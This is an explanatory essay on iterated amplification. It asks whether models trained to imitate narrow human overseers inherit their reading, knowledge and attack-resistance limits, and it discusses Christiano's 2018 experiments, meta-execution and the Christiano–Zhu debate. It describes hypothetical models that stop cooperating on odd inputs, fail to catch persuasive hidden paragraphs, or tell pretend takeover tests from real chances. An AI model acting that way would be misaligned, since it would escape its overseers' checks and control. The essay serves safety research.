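# Whether models that imitate limited human overseers keep those limits in iterated amplification

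## How iterated amplification trains a model from human work

Iterated amplification is a method for training machine-learning models on tasks that are too large for a person to demonstrate or grade. Paul Christiano proposed it and worked on it at OpenAI. A person splits a large question into smaller ones and gives those to copies of a model. The model then trains on the answers that the person and the copies reach together, and the next round starts from the improved model. Much of the method's appeal for AI safety is that each human contribution is short, rests on little reading, and comes from a kind of mind that other people understand fairly well. A model trained on these contributions may not share those limits, and part of the safety case depends on whether it does.

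The overseer is whoever's behaviour the model learns to match, which can mean a person alone or a person together with model helpers. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) describes the scheme as two alternating steps. In amplification, the overseer answers a question by delegating parts of it to copies of the model. In Cotra's example, a personal assistant gives one copy the meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the client's budget, then combines the results. In distillation, a single model trains to reproduce the answers of that slower team. Written as a program, the loop is A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is the human and A the current model. At the start A produces noise, so H ignores it and works alone, and the first distillation copies an unaided person.

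Amplification increases a system's ability but takes more time and computing, and distillation then restores the speed but loses some of the ability. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Nguyen writes that amplification raises a system's ability from X to X + a and distillation lowers it to X + a − d, so a round is worth running only if a is larger than d.

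Cotra compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network proposes moves, a tree search calls the network many times to find better ones, and the network is then trained to predict the search's results. A game of Go has a winner under the rules, but iterated amplification has no comparable test of whether advice was good, so the standard has to come from how the human splits questions and combines the answers.

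### A letter read ten words at a time

Suppose workers must judge whether a 1,280-word letter pressures its recipient into sending money, but none may read more than ten words or answer in more than five. They all learn the question beforehand, so it does not count towards the ten. A worker given more than ten words splits the text in half without reading it and passes each half to a helper. Each helper answers in at most five words, so the worker can read both answers within the limit and merge them into a new answer of at most five words. A worker given only ten words reads them and answers directly.

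The letter contains 128 pieces of ten words, so it needs 128 readers. Above them, 64 combiners merge the readers' answers in pairs, then 32 merge the results, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. These seven levels use 127 combiners, which with the readers makes 255 calls.

Versions of iterated amplification differ in how tightly they limit the human overseer. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) separates high-bandwidth overseers, who may read as much as their time permits, from low-bandwidth overseers, who see only inputs from a small finite set. Christiano guessed at a probably safe and a probably unsafe amount of reading, which Saunders estimated to be roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. Other versions allow far more. *Factored Cognition*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied this kind of teamwork, imagines workers with 15 minutes each and up to 100 assistants.

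The software that runs the tree can store every step as a decomposition trace, which records how a worker split a question, what the worker asked helpers, and how the worker combined the answers. For example, one reader might receive the words "please send the full amount by bank transfer to my" and the next reader "account before Friday or I shall have to tell your". The trace of the combiner directly above them would look like this.

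| Part of the record | Content | Words the combiner reads |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch assigned | Words 641 to 660 of the letter, hidden | 0 |
| First request | Standing question, for words 641 to 650 | 0 |
| First answer received | "asks for a bank transfer" | 5 |
| Second request | Standing question, for words 651 to 660 | 0 |
| Second answer received | "payment by Friday, or else" | 5 |
| Answer returned | "pay by Friday or else" | |

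The combiner kept the threat and dropped the bank transfer. That choice is debatable, but anyone who opens the record can see within seconds where the detail was lost. Traces also have a more practical use as training data. Ought explains that training a model to deliberate requires data on deliberation, and the only concrete way it knew to get such data was to record people's explicit actions in narrow contexts.

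With people in all 255 places, one verdict on one letter takes a lot of human work. Distillation reduces that work. In the first round, people judge ten-word pieces and the model trains on their answers. In the second, a person combines two of the model's answers, and the model trains to answer for twenty words at once. Each later round doubles the length, reaching 1,280 words in the eighth. In that round, the amplified system consists of one person and two calls to a model that already handles 640 words. After the eighth distillation, a single call to the model replaces the entire tree. A commenter under Cotra's post generalized this: with one human and two helpers per round, the model after n rounds is basically imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans, which is 255 for eight rounds.

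If the tree were infinitely deep, it would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2016), a man named Hugh can question a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. Nobody can build HCH. Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that imitation reaches it only with a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is still useful for describing what the training aims at, and Hubinger says the safety of the training target depends on whether HCH is safe.

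### Imitation and reward

Distillation can use either of two training signals. Under imitation, the overseer produces an answer and training pushes the model towards giving the same answer to the same input. A model trained this way is called an imitator. Under reward training, the model produces its own answers, the overseer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If the combiner in the table is trained by imitation, it has to write the five words that this worker would have written, while a combiner trained on reward may write any five words that this worker would rate highly, including words the worker would never have thought of. This freedom can produce better answers, but it can also produce answers that only look good to someone who has read ten words.

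Cotra puts imitation at the narrow, low-risk end of a spectrum because it keeps a model within the range of known human behaviour and severely limits what the model can do. She also counts reward training as narrow if the overseer rates how reasonable each choice looks instead of waiting to see how things turn out.

Proponents disagree about which training signal distillation should mainly rely on. In Hubinger's imitative amplification, the model learns only to copy the assisted human. Christiano, in a comment that Nguyen reproduces, prefers training the model to maximise the overseer's approval. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes distillation as a mixture of imitation, reward training and techniques for robustness. Imitation is mostly used to get the new model started. Zhu accepts that copying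 may lose small things in each round and that a hundred rounds would be worrying. He therefore expects most of the alignment guarantee to come from reward training, in which the assisted overseer audits the model's reasoning in depth at random moments and penalises anything subversive.

The idea that a model inherits human limits by copying humans fits the imitation branch of the proposal much better than the other. The imitation branch has the simplest argument for safety, and the first implementation also trained its model to predict answers, without a reward.

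### The 2018 experiments and what followed

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on puzzles. Their models were Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but they worked on short strings of symbols and knew no English. Each puzzle came with a large context, such as a graph or a table of values, and a question about it. There were five kinds:

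- where an element lands after many applications of a permutation
- the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables
- the sum of a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern
- the distance between two points in a directed graph
- which tree of a forest a given point belongs to

The permutation task shows how the decomposer split questions. Here σ(x) is where the permutation sends x. To find where x lands after 13 applications, the decomposer asks where x lands after 6 and calls the answer y. It then asks where y lands after 6 more and calls that z. Finally, it looks up σ(z) for the 13th application. This look-up is a "primitive question", which receives a correct answer straight from the context, while the model in training answers the other questions.

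No human did any of this. A hard-coded algorithm played the part of H and supplied the decompositions. Four processes then ran in parallel:

1. H answered sampled questions with the help of the current model, X, and the software stored each transcript as (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A): the question, the subquestions with their answers, and the final answer. This is a decomposition trace in compact form.
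2. A second model, the human predictor H′, trained on those transcripts to predict which subquestions H would ask and which final answer H would give.
3. H′ took over H's role and, with X as its helper, answered many more questions than H ever did.
4. X trained on the resulting pairs of question and final answer, with the steps in between left out.

H′ reads only what H read, a question and a few subanswers, while X reads the whole context. In the letter example, H′ would be a copy of the ten-word worker, and X would be the model that receives all 1,280 words. This difference matters for the question of limits, so a claim that "the model" keeps the overseer's limits needs to specify which model it means.

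X learned all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues found at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained directly on correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. The loop needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples. The loop needed far fewer because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it. Training was also stable, which was not obvious beforehand because X was learning from a team made up partly of X.

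The experiments provide almost no evidence about human limits, and the team did not present them as such evidence. An algorithm that halves exponents does not get tired, has no private knowledge, and cannot be persuaded by anything it reads. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn messy human decompositions. They also expected realistic tasks to need far more data.

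*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used human labelers and a language model, GPT-3, in a tree similar to the one for the letter. A fixed algorithm cut novels into chunks, and the model summarised the chunks and then the summaries. Without having read the whole books, the labelers wrote sample summaries for the model to copy and later compared pairs of its outputs to provide a reward. The results were mostly sensible but often missed important details, and they matched human-written summaries for about 5 per cent of books. Unlike X, this model still used the tree after training, so a reader could trace an isolated claim back to the original text. The training loop also caused a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model trains on and those it later receives, because the model trained on summaries from earlier models but then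 had to work from its own. Wu and colleagues thought this shift was worse higher up the tree.

Ought also relied on visible steps. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) argued that composing reasoning from steps people can inspect, rather than leaving it in a model's hidden state, helps interpretability and safety.

More recent systems keep the tree of subtasks but do not imitate a human worker. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses reward to train a model to invent subtasks and hand them to copies of itself, up to ten levels deep. The surrounding software limits the depth of the tree and the number of steps each copy may take, but these limits do not come from copying a person. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model also writes a list of success criteria for each subtask before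 delegating it, then scores the result itself. An outside verifier or judge is used to train the criteria. This method beat strong recursive baselines by 5.38 points on one benchmark and 13.14 on another. These systems may be safe or unsafe for other reasons, but an argument from the limits of human workers does not apply to them.

### Why the limits matter

The case for the original scheme relies heavily on that argument. Cotra hopes that the team of helpers stays aligned because each copy continues to make each decision as a human assistant would. Hubinger reasons that all the optimisation should come from people, because the target of imitative amplification consists entirely of humans and the designers control what those humans do. Both arguments get stronger as the pieces of work get smaller. A ten-word input leaves little room for a trick, an inspector can test the worker on a great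 many such inputs before trusting the arrangement, and anyone can find a bad answer in the trace.

Users, however, would get X. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that X may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They regard this as a strength, with some reason, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient. But an inspector could read all 255 records for the letter, find them all harmless, and still have examined only the source of X's training data. X itself takes all 1,280 words as a single input, including any sentence that no ten-word worker could have read in full.

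## What it would mean for a model to keep its overseer's limits

The distilled model reads 1,280 words at once, although nobody whose work went into its training data read more than ten, so it seems to have lost its teacher's reading limit. It could still have the teacher's other limits, such as the same gaps in knowledge and the same vulnerability to tricks. Whether a model keeps its overseer's limits also depends on whether it copies one worker or the whole tree, and on what counts as keeping a limit.

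### Four limits and where they come from

How much a worker reads is the easiest limit to state. In the letter example, it is ten words.

The length of an input doesn't determine how long or how hard a worker has to think about it. The question "Is 2,147,483,647 a prime number?" is five words long, but someone with only a pencil could spend days on it.

Workers also differ in what they know and can do. Someone who has never heard of advance-fee fraud may read "release fee due before your inheritance clears" as an ordinary bill.

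The remaining limit is a worker's vulnerability to attacks, which are inputs that make the worker stop cooperating. One worker may ignore flattery but give in to a threat. Let C(H) be the set of inputs that corrupt worker H. This set counts as a limit because the safety case depends on it being small, even though a person with fewer weaknesses is simply better. Presumably few ten-word messages can turn an ordinary person against the job, and other people have a fair idea of what such messages look like.

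The reading limit comes from the interface, the software that decides what appears on the worker's screen. Knowledge and susceptibility to attack are traits of the person. Thinking time depends on both, because software can end the task after thirty seconds, but people differ in how much they get done in that time. A model that replaces the worker and uses the same software will receive only ten words, however it was trained. But no interface can make the model as ignorant as the worker or as hard to bribe, so it will have those traits only if it acquires them in training.

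The limits also affect one another, because people have a lot of knowledge that they can use only when they see a whole task. Saunders makes this point in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* and credits it to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the method. Someone who would recognise a threatening letter by its tone may find nothing wrong in any ten words of it. Records of people working on ten words at a time therefore show only part of what they know, and a model trained on those records learns from people who seem more limited than they are.

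### Copying a worker and copying a tree

"Imitating the overseer" can mean copying a single worker, who maps ten words to at most five, or copying the entire tree of 255 calls, which maps 1,280 words to at most five. The 2018 experiments trained one model, the human predictor H′, to copy the worker and another, X, to copy the assembled system.

| | Copy of one worker | Copy of the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
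| Words in one input | 10 | 1,280 |
| What enforces the ten-word limit | The software that cuts up the letter | Nothing |
| Calls needed to judge the letter | 255 | 1 |
| What an inspector can read afterwards | 255 short steps | The verdict |
| Human work needed to check one answer | One short reading | 255 short readings, or one person who trusts two model answers |

A model that copies the worker literally keeps the reading limit, but the limit may restrict the model less than it restricts the worker. Reading only ten words limits the new information the model receives, but not what it can infer from them. After training on many thousands of letters, a model that receives "account before Friday or I shall have to tell your" might predict much of the surrounding letter. A person can also guess, but has read far fewer letters to base the guess on.

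The worker's reading limit no longer applies to a copy of the tree, because no worker ever faced an input of 1,280 words, but we can still test whether the copy behaves as though it read the letter in ten-word pieces. Suppose the letter's author replaces "please send the full amount by bank transfer to my" with "kindly send the whole sum by bank transfer to my". If the reader responsible for those words answers "asks for a bank transfer" in both cases, everyone above that reader receives the same information, and a tree of consistent workers must return the same verdict. The copy sees the changed wording, and if it returns a different verdict, it is using information that the tree discards. That might make it more accurate, since tone is evidence of pressure, but it also shows that the copy does not have the tree's information bottleneck.

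### Three senses of keeping a limit

The weakest sense is that the model gives the overseer's answers on the inputs used in training. "The same answer" needs some care because people are inconsistent. The combiner who wrote "pay by Friday or else" on Monday might write "demands transfer before Friday" on Tuesday. An imitator should therefore match the probabilities of the worker's answers. Let H(y|x) be the probability that the worker gives answer y to input x, and M(y|x) the model's probability of doing so. A standard training method minimises

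L(M) = E over x drawn from D of [ −Σ H(y|x) log M(y|x) ],

where D is the distribution of training inputs and the sum runs over possible answers y. The loss is smallest when M equals H on every input that D can produce. An input to which D gives probability zero adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model does with it.

A stronger sense requires the model to give the same answers as the worker on new inputs. These may come from the same source as the training inputs, such as next month's letters from the same postbag. Machine learning often works well on such inputs, and developers can measure how well by holding some letters back from training. New inputs may also come from a different source, such as a fraudster who has studied the model. Good results on the held-back letters give little information about results on the fraudster's letters, because the fraudster looks specifically for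 inputs on which the model and the worker give different answers.

In the third sense, a model keeps its overseer's limits if it does no more computation internally than the overseer did. This is hard to define because the comparison could count seconds, elementary operations, steps that must happen one after another, or only certain kinds of thinking, such as planning. For example, a worker with thirty seconds cannot search a file of known fraud cases, but a model that learned the file during training might recognise a case in a fraction of a second. The model would meet the time limit while using the results of far more work than the limit was meant to allow.

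Extra computation does not imply different answers. One imitator might map ten words to five by simple association. Another might use a detailed model of the worker, including her mood and education, to predict what she would write. The two could give the same output on every input. The extra computation would hardly matter for safety if someone could confirm that they did, but nobody can confirm this for long inputs. On inputs where a model departs from the worker, one with a lot of unused ability can do more damage than a simple one.

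Strict requirements that a model copy a person exactly and that it be small may conflict. Predicting the person exactly, including slips and hesitations, could take more computation than the person's own conscious reasoning did.

### Why training alone does not guarantee the limits

The worry about imitators can be set out as an argument:

1. The safety case for imitation relies on the human overseer's limits.
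2. Training compares the model with the human only on a sample of inputs.
3. Many functions from inputs to answers agree with the human on that sample.
4. Some of those functions lack the human's limits.
5. Therefore, training alone does not guarantee that the model has those limits.

The version of the method determines how far the safety case relies on human limits, and on which ones. With high-bandwidth overseers, who may read freely, Saunders lists as reasons for optimism that the system would approach problems as people do, use common sense about human motives and produce fewer weird surprises. These reasons depend on human traits rather than on a ten-word window. With low-bandwidth overseers, the safety case depends mostly on the window. Saunders thinks it would be inaccurate to say that this version of the AI learns to reason from humans, because people must first work out an explicit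 way of reasoning, which the AI then learns. He warns against counting the advantages of both versions at once. Someone who relies on human common sense should worry about a model that loses it, even if the model never reads more than ten words. If the safety case relies mainly on audits of the model's reasoning, losing either kind of limit weakens it less.

The claim that training covers only a sample has one exception. Saunders points out that if the worker can receive only finitely many inputs, one could record what it does with each of them and replace it with a lookup table. For 10⁸ inputs, the size that Christiano guessed was probably safe, a thousand people sharing the inputs would finish in about 35 days if they spent ten seconds on each input and worked eight hours a day. The table would then match the recorded answers on every possible input.

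Saunders's ten-word estimate assumes typical English. If the words are arbitrary and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, 10⁸ inputs cover only two-word phrases, while ten-word phrases have 10⁴⁰ combinations. An attacker has no reason to write typical English, so a table of ordinary phrases leaves out the inputs that matter most, unless the software also rejects everything not in the table.

Without a complete table, developers have to rely on random checks. If the model and worker agree on 10,000 randomly drawn inputs, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of disagreement is below about 0.03 per cent. Among 10⁸ equally likely inputs, that still allows up to about 30,000 disagreements. This many might be acceptable for ordinary post, but an attacker needs only one. A copy of the whole tree is harder to check, because each honest comparison takes 255 short readings and the range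 of possible letters is far larger.

Developers can keep training the model after release on new letters as they arrive, with people supplying the right answers. This narrows the gap between training and use, but the model has often already acted on a letter by the time anyone checks it. Some inputs cannot safely go into the sample. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes", meaning that an AI must reject catastrophically dangerous options even though nobody can safely test for this directly. Developers can give a model a pretend chance to take over a bank's payment system, but giving it a real one would be reckless. If the model can tell the two apart, its good conduct in the pretend case is weak evidence of how it would act in the real one.

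Many functions agree with the worker on every sampled input. With N possible inputs, k of them sampled, and m permitted answers, there are m^(N−k) such functions. If the only answers are yes and no, and the sample covers 1 million of 100 million inputs, there are 2 to the power of 99 million.

It is also easy to construct functions that fit the training data but lack the limits. Suppose a letter contains a forty-word paragraph that would persuade anyone who read it in full to declare the letter harmless. The tree splits the paragraph among at least four readers, so none of them sees the whole argument. A copy of the tree could match its verdict on every ordinary letter and still declare this one harmless because of the paragraph. If no training letter contains anything similar, the copy and the tree give the same verdicts on all the training data. Similarly, a copy of a single worker could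 match her on every sampled input but stop cooperating when given one odd string of words that would only puzzle her.

The conclusion follows if "guarantee" is taken literally. But the argument treats all functions that fit the data alike, while gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network, must favour some over others. If it picked among them at random, no network would work on data it had not seen, as networks in fact do. Perhaps it favours the human-like functions. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before it starts copying a worker, and "answer as this kind of person would" may be a rule it can learn quickly and apply broadly.

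This reply is partly convincing for a copy of a single worker, but it applies to some limits better than others. Suppose a worker adds pairs of numbers and slips at random once in a hundred sums. A model that adds correctly agrees with her 99 per cent of the time, and it can't predict her slips from the inputs. Correct addition is therefore easier to learn than her addition, and the model's most likely answer is better than hers. If she instead always forgets to carry the one, the mistake is predictable and training rewards the model for copying it. A learner's preferences could therefore preserve the systematic gaps in a person's knowledge while losing her random slips. Those preferences offer less reassurance about attacks, because ordinary data contain few attacks to learn from.

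The same consideration suggests the opposite for a copy of the tree. The model receives all 1,280 words of the letter, so the easiest way to predict the verdict may be to read the letter as a whole, which is the kind of shortcut Christiano's team expected. There is no obvious reason why the model would instead simulate 128 readers who each see ten words.

A commenter under Saunders's post distinguished defining a good target from hitting it. The commenter's example was evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced humans, who pursue many other things. The commenter was optimistic about iterated amplification as a way to define a target but very worried about hitting it, though probably no more than for other methods based on machine learning. A ten-word worker may be an excellent target, but the five-step argument shows that we can't assume the model shares the worker's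 good qualities without evidence.

### Whether safety requires human-like generalisation

A model that departs from its overseer on unfamiliar inputs is not necessarily dangerous. Alex Zhu, who later wrote the FAQ on Christiano's agenda, argued with Christiano about this in a 2018 online discussion.

Zhu started from knowledge that people have but cannot easily explain. He gave the example of Google's founders, who needed a chief executive who was technical, brilliant and a hippie at heart. The hippie part would be very hard to explain to a slick business graduate. He also described a socially awkward friend who took slips of paper with clever replies on dates and read from them when he was stuck. One can tell the friend to stop using the slips, but it is much harder to explain what is wrong with them so that he can avoid every similar mistake. Zhu expected AI systems to be like this friend,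 and he feared that passing a person's judgement through many such assistants would badly distort it.

He summed up his view in four claims. An AI has to learn human representations, meaning roughly the concepts in which people think, if it is to generalise as people do. On sufficiently general and open-ended tasks, it has to generalise as people do to be safe, because otherwise a well-meant error could be catastrophic. On many narrow tasks, such as playing Go and probably proving theorems, it can be safe without generalising as people do. And if people can break an open-ended task into such narrow ones, human-like generalisation is unnecessary there too. By the last claim, iterated amplification might be safe without human-like generalisation, since reading ten words and answering in five is a very narrow task. The discussion could not settle how many open-ended tasks can be broken up this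 way.

Christiano replied that the examples were good evidence of how much people know implicitly, but did not show that an AI needs human representations to be safe. He agreed that AI systems were likely to generalise differently from people, and for that reason he strongly believed that alignment should not rest on detailed claims about how an AI will generalise to a new distribution. He wanted separate assurances that the system would perform well and that it would stay under control. In his view, good performance concerned only the inputs on which the model trains, so it did not depend on generalisation to others. Control did involve unfamiliar inputs, but he did not think that making the system generalise like a human was the only way to maintain it, or an especially promising one.

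Part of the dispute was about how common harmless-looking but catastrophic errors would be. Christiano thought they would be rare, and it did not seem to him that human-like generalisation would prevent the ones he could imagine, such as accidentally starting a nuclear war. Zhu thought that an AI must at least know when to ask. He called a system "high-impact calibrated" if, whenever its user would consider an action high-impact, the system recognises this with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Learning to do this from examples would require good generalisation. Christiano answered that recognising a big decision is much easier than making it well. For example, it takes little wisdom to see that an agreement binding all one's future behaviour is important, even if it takes a great deal to judge whether the agreement is good. He thought it implausible that an AI could be very smart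 in other ways and still fail to see this.

Wei Dai, who had started the discussion, asked why that combination was implausible. Amplification may improve some abilities faster than others, and nobody had shown that the abilities needed to notice trouble would be among the faster ones. This seems the stronger point for the letter's readers. Working through ten-word windows, they might become excellent at counting demands for money long before they could recognise a politely worded threat.

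Part of the remaining disagreement between Christiano and Zhu comes from how Christiano defined alignment. He called an AI aligned if it was trying to do what its user wanted. This ruled out an AI that secretly plotted against its user, but not one that made a mistake, possibly a terrible one, by failing to notice a moral problem. Zhu was asking whether the system would be safe, and a well-intentioned system can still cause a disaster. *Well-intentioned non-neurotypical ultra-assistants* illustrates a similar concern with an eager, brilliant and extremely non-neurotypical friend who has free rein to find someone a romantic partner and is drastically more powerful than that person. A commenter objected that the problem was mere ignorance, which more intelligence would cure. The essay's author agreed that a smart enough system with correctly specified values would get things right, but worried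 about the period before it was smart enough.

So neither Zhu nor Christiano expected a trained model to keep human limits on new inputs by default. Zhu concluded that open-ended uses would be dangerous, and Christiano that the protection had to come from somewhere else. This weakens the argument that a distilled model is safe because it will keep behaving like a person in strange situations, since Christiano, who invented the method, said nobody should rely on that.

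In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith does not think that safe motivations have to be especially human-like. But he grants that less human-like motivations make it harder to ensure safe behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, even in an AI that is not faking good behaviour. On this view, a model that becomes less human-like needs stronger safeguards of other kinds.

### Which limits to keep

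The limit on knowledge and skill is the one designers want to remove, at least for the system as a whole. If 255 people together could do no more than one of them, there would be no reason to organise them. But it matters how the system gains ability. A tree of ordinary workers can reach a verdict that none of them could reach alone, and an inspector can still follow each step. If a model trained to copy a human reader instead spots fraud from a pattern in ten words that no person knows about, the verdict may also improve, but tests of the human reader can no longer be used to judge what the model can do.

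Nobody wants the model to keep human slowness, since distillation is meant to remove it. But people may want to keep the assurance that a worker with thirty seconds cannot form and carry out a long plan. Giving the model the same time limit would not provide that assurance, which requires a restriction on what the model computes.

The reading limit is worth keeping when the safety case relies on tests of workers on short inputs. Copies of single workers can keep it, but they need many calls per letter. A copy of the whole tree avoids those calls by dropping the limit, so its developers need some other protection against long attacks.

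C(H) is the set of inputs that corrupt the human overseer, and C(M) is the set that corrupt the model. Safety requires every input in C(M) to be in C(H) as well, and the smaller C(M) is, the better. An exact imitator is therefore not ideal for resisting attacks, because its C(M) equals C(H). It has all of the overseer's weaknesses, and 255 copies of it share them. An inexact imitator may lose some of these weaknesses and acquire others that no human has.

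Imitation training does not distinguish between the limits people want and the ones they don't. One worker misses a fraud because she has never heard of that kind of fraud, and another refuses a bribe hidden in the letter. Both workers write short answers, and the training loss pushes the model to reproduce both of these limits.

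## How much the overseer is allowed to read

An overseer in iterated amplification might see only ten words of a letter or have all day to study it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a high-bandwidth overseer who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each input and may read freely, including everything that helpers send back. The main requirement is that this person tries to be helpful. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a finite set. This limit applies to helpers' answers as well as to the original question, and the overseer has to pass anything larger to another copy without looking at it.

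Letting an overseer read more at once preserves more of a person's judgement, but it also lets in more attacks. A long letter can contain blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument, and a worker who succumbs to either can repeat it in a report to the next worker. The more copies work on a problem, the more likely it is that at least one will succumb. Limiting the overseer to short inputs should prevent this by leaving so few possible inputs that people can check them in advance, though the argument for this has gaps. The limit also removes abilities that people have only when they see a whole task. Much of the 2018 debate about the method concerned whether a system could do without those abilities.

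### How small the safe set is

The limits of roughly 10 and 38 words come from two guesses by Christiano, that 10⁸ is probably safe and 10³⁰ is probably unsafe. Saunders also converted these numbers into limits on other kinds of material.

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
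| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Twenty-four pixels make an image six pixels wide and four high. Even at the size that Christiano considered unsafe, nobody could recognise a face.

The limit for typical English might be closer to five words than ten. A choice among 10⁸ possibilities carries about 26.6 bits of information, so ten words would carry about 2.7 bits each, as if only about six words could plausibly come next at any point. A phrase read out of context is less predictable than that, because nearly any word could come first.

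Christiano was also using his numbers to estimate something different, which was how many queries someone could draw at random before one was an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ draws to contain none and "pretty unsafe" relying on 10³⁰, and he was not sure where in between attacks would start to appear. He assumed the draws came from a person who thinks up varied questions without malice. Common questions would come up repeatedly and strange ones almost never.

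Saunders's version limits the size of the set of permitted queries, and setting a minimum probability for each query limits it too. Probabilities add up to at most one, so no more than 10⁸ queries can each have a probability of at least one in 10⁸. If designers permit only queries that are at least that likely, the set is as small as Saunders requires. But a set that small can still contain very unlikely queries. For example, there are fewer than 12 million strings of five lowercase letters, and most are gibberish that no sensible person would ever draw. Christiano's guess gives no assurance about how a worker would react to them.

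The guess is also weaker for rare queries than for common ones. If a query has a probability of one in 10⁸, then 10⁸ draws have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Nobody had made the draws, so Christiano was reporting an intuition about what a search would find.

### From a day's work to a few words

The limit on how much the overseer reads was added to the proposal later. In March 2016, Wei Dai described Christiano's basic agent to him as something like an upload, a digital copy of a person, that works for one subjective day and must write down any thoughts it wants to save before it resets. Christiano did not object. In October 2016, he published his idea for protecting the system against attacks by replacing the day's work with very small inputs.

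Dai thought many people who understood the change still relied on intuitions from the earlier version, and he wished Christiano had told readers in big letters to discard them. In the earlier version, a group of people who each have a day can read, take notes, argue and use common sense. The lowest-level agents in the later version would have none of a person's usual understanding of language or sense of what others want, and Dai expected their deliberations to be very alien.

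The two versions also require different preparation. With high-bandwidth overseers, the main uncertainty is whether hard tasks break into pieces that fit the time available. Saunders asks whether people could solve a textbook mathematics problem by delegating to others who do not understand the material, if everyone has only fifteen minutes. If they can, they may also be able to work out many difficult matters as they arise. For example, someone could summarize the relevant factors for a highly competent person, who might decide well enough without an explicit theory of decision-making.

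With low-bandwidth overseers, nobody may read the summary, so people must work out beforehand how to divide tasks into tiny pieces usefully and safely. They also need an explicit method for approaching unanswered philosophical questions. Saunders thought this made the approach considerably harder, and he became more nervous about whether it would work once he concluded that Christiano had low-bandwidth overseers in mind.

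### Meta-execution

Christiano calls his procedure for working with narrow readers meta-execution. Its basic object is a message, which is a short text with pointers to other messages or to agents. A worker might read "Which is larger, [red] or [blue]?", where each bracketed word points to a hidden message of any size. The worker can pass a pointer on without knowing what it leads to.

There are four things a worker can do:

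- open a pointer and read the message behind it
- create a new agent
- send a message to an agent and see the reply
- finish by composing a reply to whoever asked the question

A worker can put pointers into outgoing messages, so a question about an entire 1,280-word letter may be only a few words long.

Messages and agents never change. If a worker asks a helper to sort the list [purple], the reply contains a pointer to a new list, [black], and [purple] stays as it was. After agent A answers a question, the software keeps both the original A, who has not seen the question, and a new version, A′, who remembers it. Christiano chose this design because a worker who could alter shared material would need to know how everyone else was using it, while one who only answers questions needs to know only what a helpful answer would be.

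A budget stops the process from running forever. The first agent might receive 10⁹ operations. An agent uses one operation each time it views or sends a message, and it must give part of its remaining budget to any helper it consults. The helper can return whatever it does not use.

The final answer may be too long for anyone to read, so the software extracts it one character at a time. It requests the first character, then the text that remains without it. It identifies each character by its code number, which it determines through yes-or-no questions about whether the number is zero and whether it is even.

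To see how this would work on a real task, Dai proposed finding the meaning of a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who could not sit still for long. Christiano sketched one path through the tree. The first worker sees a question about the meaning of a sentence and a pointer to its list of words, but not the words themselves. The worker goes through the possible ways of splitting the list in two and asks helpers about each part.

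| Question | What stays hidden behind pointers |
|---|---|
| What does the sentence mean? | All 20 words |
| What are the most plausible meanings of the left part, and how plausible is each? | "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" |
| What are the most plausible meanings of the right part, and how plausible is each? | "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time" |
| What could each pair of meanings mean together, and how plausible is the combination? | The list of pairs |

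One meaning of the left part is roughly "a noun phrase that refers to [y] and implies [x]". One meaning of the right part is "a verb phrase that implies [z] and means that its subject satisfies [w]". A worker who combines them can answer that [y] satisfies [w] and that the speaker also implies [x] and [z]. This requires some knowledge of how nouns and verbs fit together, but the worker never learns that the sentence is about children.

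Other helpers judge whether the combined meaning is plausible. They consider what would follow if it were true, which other expressions would mean the same thing, and how likely anyone is to want to say it. The worker at the top then compares the results from all the ways of dividing the sentence.

The sentence could perhaps also mean that the undisciplined children in general tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano doubted that the tree could find this reading without searching a very large database for similar usage or explicitly searching nearby meanings that the speaker might have confused with it. Someone who simply reads the sentence may notice the ambiguity without being able to explain how.

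The work in this sketch also grows quickly. A 20-word sentence can be divided in 19 places, and each part needs dividing in turn. If helpers start afresh every time, they must answer 3¹⁹, or about 1.16 billion, questions about what phrases mean, which exceeds the budget of 10⁹ operations even before anyone asks about plausibility. The sentence contains only 210 different runs of adjacent words, so storing and reusing answers would remove most of the repetition. Christiano acknowledged that working through the whole tree is exponentially slow, so the method relies on distillation.

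### What an amplified lookup table can do

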